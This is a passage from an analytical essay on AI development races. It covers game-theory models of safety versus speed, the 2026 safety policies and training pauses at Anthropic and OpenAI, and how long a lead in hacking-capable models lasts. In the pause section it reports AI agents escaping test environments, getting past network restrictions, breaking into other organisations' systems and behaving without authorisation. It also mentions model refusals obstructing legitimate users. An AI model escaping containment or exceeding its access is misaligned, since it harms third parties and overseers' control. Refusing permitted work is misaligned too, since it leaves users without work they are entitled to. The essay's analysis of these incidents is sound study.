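If the result is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. The gain from cutting safety doesn't depend on the number of teams, n, but the loss shrinks as n grows, because a team in a crowded field rarely wins and so rarely suffers from its own lack of care.

| Spread of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Safety with two teams | Safety with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
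| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 40% |

Subtracting each figure from 100 per cent gives the risk of disaster, which in the first row rises from 50 per cent with two teams to 80 per cent with five. When μ is 1, full precautions set a team back by as much as the whole difference in skill between the strongest and weakest possible teams. When μ is 2, skill matters more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

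*Racing to the Precipice* is about teams in general. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies its model to companies and suggests that their enmity may be below 1, either because being first may not be worth very much or because a disaster could damage the wider economy they all depend on.

### Why knowing more can make the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information raises the risk. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

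| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it also has to cut its precautions if the runner-up is close. Its safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30 per cent of full precautions, and one that is 0.1 ahead takes 10 per cent. In this model, a follower can make the leader less careful just by narrowing the gap, before it has built anything dangerous.

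Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to a race in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices, which a single-round model can't capture. We can't infer from an experiment like this how a company's board would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

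### Dividing the money and the prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The firms share a limited pool of resources, which they divide between speed and safety, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model each new team brings its own capability to the race. When more firms share the same pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

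Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level. The assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits an industry that is short of chips or skilled people, but it fits less well when newcomers bring their own money.

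Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the reasons that laboratories have for hurrying. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on improving its models during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A month's delay gives safety research more time and so can reduce the accumulated hazard, a measure of catastrophic risk that adds up from month to month. A laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

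N × r + k × (N − 1) × w

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, k is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and w is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. In Gan's main case there are three laboratories, r is 0.25 per cent, k is 7.5 per cent and w is one half. The required reduction is then about 8.3 per cent a month:

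- Impatience adds 0.25 points, because later profits are worth less.
- Shared danger adds 0.5 points, because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it creates.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5 points.

If all the laboratories followed one rule that maximised their joint profit, a reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough, because delaying everyone does not change any laboratory's odds of winning. Gan calculates that racing takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 per cent of the time, while the joint rule takes 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 per cent.

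Gan acknowledges that these figures are illustrative. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose k so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research, so the contest looks large partly because it has to account for whatever spending the other two motives don't explain. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the joint rule, but removing it after the shared danger closes only 39 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the two figures are 69 and 20 per cent. The joint rule also has laboratories spending just 0.06 per cent of their compute on research, which is close to a standstill and a good reason not to take the exact numbers literally.

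The effect of adding laboratories probably deserves more weight. The risk is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. In these cases, Gan keeps the industry's total hazard fixed at a given speed, so the risk rises only because laboratories have stronger incentives to hurry. If each new laboratory also adds its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case from one laboratory to five.

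Gan also describes a case in which diffusion removes the pressure to race. If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying. Each laboratory's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would take into account all the danger its work added. The laboratories would then slow to the pace set by the joint rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, however, and Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals. The model is also about AI escaping its developers' control, so it doesn't cover what attackers might do with published findings.

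### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

One might expect a large enough catastrophe to make everyone careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if everyone suffers equally. Tan compares the payoffs of two players, a leader that deploys AGI and a follower that doesn't:

leader = (1 − S) × q × V − (1 − q) × D − I

follower = S × q × V − (1 − q) × D

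V is the value of AGI, q is the probability that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the value, D is the cost of a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. The catastrophe term is the same on both lines, so it cancels out. Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × q), however large D is.

Suppose, using invented figures, that deployment costs $10 billion, AGI is safe with probability 0.8, the follower gets nothing and a catastrophe costs $1,000 billion. Each player would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion, but the leader makes an expected loss unless AGI is worth at least $262.5 billion. Between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both players rush into a deployment that loses money on average. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe raises the upper limit to $512.5 billion but does not change the lower limit.

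The result assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys anyway, just as soon and just as dangerously, so waiting protects nobody. If a player's restraint might lead its rival to hold back too, the catastrophe matters to its decision again. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint is stable when the loss from a catastrophe would exceed what the first mover could gain. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, when the rival's acceleration isn't yet a given.

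The risk grows when each developer thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.80. Each then expects that going first would lower the chance of a $1,000 billion catastrophe by 5 percentage points, a benefit of $50 billion. That is more than the cost of deployment, so each would deploy even an AGI with no commercial value. This motive gets stronger as the feared catastrophe gets worse. A developer that really is safer does reduce the risk by deploying before a rival that is about to deploy. But at most one of the two can be safer, and developers are poor judges of their own care.

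### When two firms can hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reply with the same kind of theory in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They consider two firms that can each see what the other does and change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm's AI model exceeds what safety knowledge can handle.

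A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If the yearly risk beyond the line is constant, there are three possibilities:

- If the risk is below (1 − g) × (α − β), firms at the safety line can't agree to stay there, and both race.
- If it is between (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, there is one equilibrium in which both race and another in which they keep pace with safety knowledge.
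- If it is above (1 − g) × α, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

In an invented example, a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and safety knowledge advances at half speed. The boundaries are 5 and 10 per cent a year. Below 5 per cent, even two firms that trusted each other would earn more if both raced. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both would be better off if both held back, but neither wants to do so alone. Above 10 per cent, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival won't. If safety knowledge advanced at nine tenths of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 1 and 2 per cent, because holding back would cost little.

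A shared catastrophe can deter these firms because a leader that slows down makes the world safer, at least for a while. In Tan's model, by contrast, somebody always deploys. Which model fits better depends on how close the rival is, since the leader's pause adds real safety if the rival is months behind but very little if the rival is about to release an equally dangerous AI system.

Restraint also requires each firm to notice when the other breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model to laboratories that keep new AI systems to themselves for a time before deploying them. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can respond, so in the middle range restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. The longest tolerable delay shrinks as the risk falls, because firms then have less reason to hold back. With the invented figures above and a discount rate of 15 per cent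 a year, it is about eight years if the risk is 8 per cent a year, two years at 6 per cent, and five months at 5.2 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model secrecy does. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch a rival cheating and respond.

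The conditions for restraint apply to two firms that both have profits to lose. A third firm that nobody watches, or one that expects to earn little unless it gambles, could end that restraint. But Fudenberg and Koh consider only lost profits, and firms that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to hold back.

| Model | What each firm chooses | Effect of more firms | What favours care |
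|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Precautions, once | More risk in most cases | Low enmity, skill that matters more than skimping |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for speed or safety | More risk | Fewer firms |
| Gan | Share of compute for research | More risk in the cases calculated | A rule for everyone, or no way to get ahead |
| Tan | Whether to deploy first | Not studied (two players) | Sharing the prize, liability |
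| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, at every moment | Not studied (two firms) | High risk, fast safety research, visible progress |

### Does safety really cost speed?

In all these models, developers give up some speed to be safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explicitly assumes that higher technical standards are costly and slow a firm down. If this assumption is wrong, much of the race argument fails. For example, if full precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model took half a point off a team's score instead of a whole point, five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 would choose 40 per cent safety instead of 20. If precautions took nothing off the score, all five would choose 100 per cent.

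Some precautions are worth taking for commercial reasons alone. Customers probably wouldn't have accepted R1-Zero's unreadable reasoning, and a model that breaks explicit instructions, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's test, is less useful as well as less safe. Companies would want to fix such faults even without competition.

Other precautions do have drawbacks for developers. Z.ai lost two weeks by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot says it gave up some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill. Testing for rare catastrophic abilities takes staff and compute without improving anything a customer would notice. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for the precautions that matter most for preventing catastrophe, but doubtful for ordinary reliability.

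### Do customers and courts reward care?

Being careful might win a developer customers or help it avoid lawsuits, and either would reduce the temptation to skimp on safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that markets give companies a fairly strong incentive to prevent accidents involving their own products, because buyers can switch to a competitor. That incentive is much weaker for catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for more insurance, but his distinction is standard in the economics of liability.

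Customers can also reward developers for being less careful. Hugging Face had a good reason to turn to GLM-5.2 when US models refused its requests, but a developer could conclude from such cases that refusals lose business.

Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would cost $500 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company, so they expect to lose only $0.5 billion. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it to society but a bad deal for the owners. A follower worth $1 billion, running the same risk, would expect to lose just $10 million. As training gets cheaper, more small developers can build a given model, and the threat of a lawsuit deters them least.

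Trout notes that one serious accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did to the nuclear industry's. This gives every developer a reason to want the industry to be careful, but each bears only part of the damage its own carelessness might cause. A small developer with little reputation to lose bears even less.

### Does the winner take all?

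Racing makes most sense when coming second is worthless, and Tan assumes it nearly is. RAND, a US research organisation, describes another view, in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI erodes. The short capability lag between models so far fits this view better, but a company whose AI did most of its research might be harder to catch.

In the example above from Tan's model, sharing the prize removes the suicide region only when the follower gets almost 49 per cent of the value. Giving the follower 40 per cent raises the prize value above which players prefer to lead from $12.5 billion to $62.5 billion. The leader still makes an expected loss if the prize is worth less than about $440 billion, so a wide suicide region remains. The risk in Gan's model is easier to reduce. Halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning lowers it from 75 per cent to 49 per cent.

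Fast diffusion makes being first less valuable, which gives developers less reason to race. But it also puts dangerous abilities in the hands of more developers, any one of which can make a harmful mistake. And as long as a lead is still worth something, a close follower may push the leader to cut its precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Would a single developer be safer?

In these models, a single developer would generally be safer because it would have no rivals to beat, but it would still take some risk. Gan's joint rule, which roughly describes how a single owner of all the laboratories would behave, leaves a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe because it counts only the industry's own losses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude only that consolidation can help in some environments.

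The models leave out several advantages of having more than one developer. Competitors look for faults in each other's models, as Anthropic did when it tested GLM-5.3. A customer let down by one model can also turn to another, as Hugging Face did. With only one developer, a flaw in its model would affect everyone who used it. That developer would also hold the concentrated power that Elizabeth Seger wants open models to prevent.

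The risk also depends on which developers remain. One developer with a 10 per cent risk is more dangerous than three with 1 per cent each, and a merger helps little if it leaves out the careless developers. In the earlier example, three careful developers and two careless ones had a combined risk of 21 per cent. If the three careful ones merged into a single company with a 1 per cent risk, the combined risk would fall only to 20 per cent.

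## Has competition weakened safety practice at the leading laboratories?

The race models predict that a developer with close rivals will cut its precautions. Competition has weakened some written commitments at the leading laboratories. But from August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also held back training and releases for safety reasons, after their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

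### Policies that depend on what rivals do

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable, and pledged to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under that version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic has revised the policy since, and version 3.4 took effect in July, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

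The October 2024 version of the old pledge already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause to the April 2025 version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that type of ability. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

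In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some precautions do society much less good unless all relevant developers take them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what other developers did.

Clauses like these could pass one developer's low standard on to the others. Suppose OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safeguards both score 80 on an invented 100-point scale, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards score 30. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 31 and still be more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind could then point to two developers with weak safeguards instead of one.

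OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent much of this, but it would work less well if several developers applied it in turn, because each would measure its own contribution against a level that the others had already raised. Suppose the yearly risk of a severe attack is 10 per cent after the rival's release, and each developer accepts any change that raises the risk by no more than a tenth of its current level. If each developer relaxes its safeguards as far as this rule allows, the risk is 11 per cent after the first, 12.1 per cent after the second and 16.1 per cent after the fifth, a total rise of 61 per cent.

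The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival barely limits it if the rival has hardly any safeguards, as Anthropic's researchers judged to be true of GLM-5.3. How far OpenAI could relax its own safeguards therefore depends mainly on how much more its models can do than the rival's. In July, leading US models could fully exploit browser flaws that Kimi K3 could not, so removing their safeguards would have given attackers an ability they couldn't get from a model they could download. Once an open-weight model can fully exploit such flaws, OpenAI's clause would let it relax its safeguards much further.

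There is a good argument for such clauses, but it covers only misuse. If attackers can already download an equally strong model without safeguards, another company's refusals mostly obstruct legitimate users, as they did when Hugging Face was analysing the July break-in. The argument doesn't justify relaxing containment, because a rival's failure to contain its agents doesn't make anyone else's agents safer to run.

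Anthropic's condition for pausing depends on how close its rivals are, not on how careful they are. Anthropic would not have to pause if a rival were one month behind, even a perfectly careful one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Unless a few months count as a significant lead, the policy would seldom require a pause.

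Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest case of competition weakening a commitment, because the company gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason. But this is only the company's own account. Anthropic may also have found the promised safeguards too hard to build in time, which would have been more embarrassing to admit.

### What former employees have said

Several researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 described pressure inside the company. Mrinank Sharma, who had led its Safeguards Research Team, wrote in a public letter in February that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complains that the letter contains almost no specifics, and the passages he quotes don't mention competitors. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI, said when he resigned in September that the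 two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to AP's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team, attributes the end of the pause commitment to competitive pressure. Zarkesh gives the same explanation for Anthropic's reversal of its decision to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which a supplier keeps no record of a customer's requests. Records make misuse easier to investigate, but some business customers don't want a supplier to keep any, and they can switch to another supplier.

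People who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of a company's staff. But Zarkesh's claim about the pause commitment matches Anthropic's own explanation, and Coxon had seen both companies from the inside.

### The pauses of 2026

| Announced (2026) | Company | What it held back | What preceded it, or the reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
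| 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments | Claude models had broken into three organisations |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had got past network restrictions during training |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | "A higher standard of safety" |
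| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to help build their successors, for 14 days | To slow AI's improvement of itself |

In August OpenAI also moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI evidently continued the Astra line, since Gray Swan's tests include a GPT-6.2 Astra.

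Amodei announced Anthropic's November measures in an essay. The company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was using the time to move more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Before adopting major new training methods, it was checking whether they make models less safe or harder to monitor, a step that a developer in a hurry can easily skip.

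Anthropic had recently paused general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one of them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published a statement. They wrote that OpenAI had paused work in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders people's control over the future. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) also reproduces a post by Altman calling for limits on how smart such systems may become relative to people. He admitted this was not a natural position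 for him, because he loves "technological acceleration".

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. The limits Altman and Brockman proposed would depend on an agreement among laboratories.

### What the delays cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of it. METR, a non-profit that Anthropic had let examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, stopping all development for six weeks would have lost Anthropic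 about as much progress as it made in 12 weeks the year before.

But Anthropic delayed only pre-training, and developers now get much of their progress from post-training. Anthropic did also move people away from reinforcement learning, which would have slowed post-training somewhat.

The cost of the 14-day wait depends on how much a new model speeds up research. If it makes the company's researchers m times as fast as the old model did, then the work they do during a wait of w days would have taken only w ÷ m days with the new one. The company therefore loses

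delay = w × (1 − 1 ÷ m)

| Length of the wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model doubles its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

The table includes longer waits because Amodei recommends that laboratories wait 60 to 90 days. The gap between that and the 14 days Anthropic waits on its own is probably the best available clue to how much competition reduces Anthropic's caution. Reuters sees the gap as a sign of the pressure on laboratories to satisfy investors. It could also partly reflect caution about an untried rule, since Amodei called the 14 days experimental and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait. The two waits may not apply to the same models. Amodei's longer wait is for much more capable models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*,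 whereas the 14 days apply to every Anthropic model that "advances the frontier".

### What explains the restraint?

Companies tend to give reasons that reflect well on them, so the timing and content of a pause are better evidence of its cause than the announcement.

Incidents explain OpenAI's training pauses well. The August pause followed one escape, the September pause came within days of another, and each time OpenAI stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. Anthropic's August measures similarly fit its own break-ins.

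The November delay is harder to explain. Amodei denied that a safety or security incident, or even a credible concern about one, had caused it. There is some reason to believe him, because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and a false denial could have led to lawsuits. But the incidents may still have influenced him indirectly. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that AI development had to slow down. The break-ins happened during those months. The first of his two stated concerns was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

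Public pressure can explain only some of the pauses. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon resigned on 9 September. OpenAI announced its first pause three weeks before the resignation, although the Hugging Face break-in had by then been public for a month.

Fear of regulation may have contributed in November. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects to be regulated has good reason to look responsible and help write the rules. But a company that only wanted to prevent regulation would be unlikely to ask, as Amodei did, for regulators who could block training and for states to be free to go further than federal law.

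A comfortable lead also doesn't explain why both companies paused, since Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't each have been well ahead of the other. They may have felt safe enough from Chinese competitors, and each could slow down more easily if the other was doing the same. Anthropic announced its six-week delay after OpenAI had paused twice, but neither company has said that the other's pauses influenced it.

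Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks and had fallen below the offer price the week before, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay, but it is hard to reconcile with investors expecting serious damage from the delay. If caution does little to put off investors, Anthropic gave up less than Amodei suggests, and its rivals could do the same.

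Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. He points out that in September Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. Amodei has since delayed a model, which answers part of this criticism. But Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading, too late to affect the price at which it sold them.

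### Does believing that you are the careful one feed the race?

In his letter dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh writes that Anthropic's founders sincerely believed the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He argues that anyone at Anthropic who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety when caution might let a rival overtake it.

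He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company wasn't sure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it saw progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

Zarkesh also thinks the belief is hard to correct from inside the company. The better Anthropic's employees think of OpenAI, the harder it is to justify their own acceleration on safety grounds, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. He writes that he didn't recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. His account offers a psychological explanation for a result in Tan's race model, in which two developers both rush to deploy because each thinks its own AI is safer.

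He believes that Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier itself and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He also thinks it has helped Chinese developers, who can learn from its models through distillation, and that its hostile attitude to its competitors and to China has made cooperation harder. He doesn't estimate how large these effects are. METR's finding shows that Anthropic's own development has become faster, but not whether its rivals sped up in response.

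Zarkesh also gives Anthropic credit for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next model and moving researchers to safety work. Those decisions count against the strongest version of his argument, because a company that could justify any compromise to stay ahead would not have made them.

Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report that Faisal cites, but Amodei (2026) covers some of the same ground in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a successful and careful company can get others to copy it. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his account, other companies can adopt the safety methods that the careful company publishes, and they have to match its practices if they want the same recruits. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular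 practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits do, those rivals almost always become much more interested in the practice.

He also concedes Zarkesh's main point, that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks the strategy still works for a company that isn't in the lead, but less powerfully.

Whether a careful developer does more good by taking part depends largely on how it affects the other developers. Suppose two developers each have a 5 per cent risk of deploying a dangerous model in a given year, a third, more careful developer has a 1 per cent risk, and their mistakes are independent.

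| What the careful developer does | Chance of at least one dangerous deployment |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 9.8% |
| Takes part and has no effect on the others | 10.7% |
| Takes part and lowers each rival's risk to 4% | 8.8% |
| Takes part and raises each rival's risk to 6% | 12.5% |
| Stays out, and a developer with a 5% risk takes its place | 14.3% |

Even a careful developer adds some risk. To justify taking part, it has to offset that risk, either by lowering each rival's risk by about half a percentage point or by keeping out a less careful company. Amodei thinks Anthropic has made its rivals more careful, while Zarkesh suspects it has made them more reckless, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

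The table also leaves out whether the careful developer needs to lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could have much of the same influence from second place. He regards even Anthropic's standards as "woefully inadequate", so getting others to match them would achieve little. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice mainly to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

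The best argument for leading is that only a leader can slow the frontier by waiting. A six-week pause by the leader delays the next advance by up to six weeks, unless a rival overtakes it during the pause, while the same pause by a company three months behind delays nothing. This is also the most charitable reading of Anthropic's decision to tie pausing to its lead. A leader can also learn about new dangers first, because it is the first to have a model that poses them.

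A lead helps in this way only if the company is willing to use it up, and Zarkesh complains that Anthropic set a very high bar for any decision that risked falling behind. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out. In January Anthropic will have to decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin training the delayed model, and its rivals may have released new models by then.

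## Does the leaders' head start protect anyone?

A leader that finds a dangerous ability first can warn the people who will have to deal with it later. Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that governments prepare during the time before such an ability becomes widely available. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, developed the idea in a 2025 essay on AI misuse. She thinks that nonproliferation, which means trying to keep an ability from most people, can't work for long as costs fall, and that enforcing it would take intrusive controls. She prefers adaptation, which means accepting that the ability will spread and using the delay to make society harder to harm.

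The leaders' head start protects people only if somebody notices the danger, a working defence exists, and people can install it before less careful developers catch up. If noticing takes one month, preparing the defence takes two and installing it takes three, a six-month head start is just long enough. The hacking models of 2026 are the best test so far of whether a head start protects people.

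### How Anthropic used its lead

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model only to defenders. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, the members were a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them $100 million in free use of the model and pledged another $4 million in cash donations. It had already used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which two former US officials discussed in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, had gone unnoticed for 27 years in free software that people in the field had considered secure.

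Anthropic noticed the danger early, but it took longer to establish how large it was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building working attacks, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months.

The review expressed less confidence that the model was much better at finding flaws. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262 per cent more. But Glasswing's members also had a large budget for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

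Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic credit Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and the people who run the software install it.

The head start also went only to those Anthropic admitted. India sought access to Mythos for its critical infrastructure, but *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, objected that a change in US foreign policy could cut off any country that relied on Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source software developers and small security teams.

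### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months after Anthropic's announcement, and planned to release the weights two weeks later. If GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Glasswing's head start lasted just under five months. That includes Z.ai's own two-week delay, during which vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to run tests, but many organisations take longer to install a single update.

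| Test | Who reported it | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Z.ai | 84.5% | No figure | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, average score | Z.ai | 54.4% | No figure | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts | No figure |

CyberGym uses 1,507 past software flaws. The model gets a description of each flaw and must make the program crash, so the test is closer to confirming known flaws than to discovering new ones. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached the highest realistic score, partly because some descriptions are too vague. If so, GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 are both near the top of the test, and it can no longer separate them, even though GLM-5.3 leads by 0.7 points.

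On ExploitBench, which is harder, GLM-5.3 scored almost 24 points below Mythos 5. But it did about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell. Kumari reports counts of complete attacks from Anthropic's own tests, which work out to 12 per cent of attempts for GLM-5.3 and 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance.

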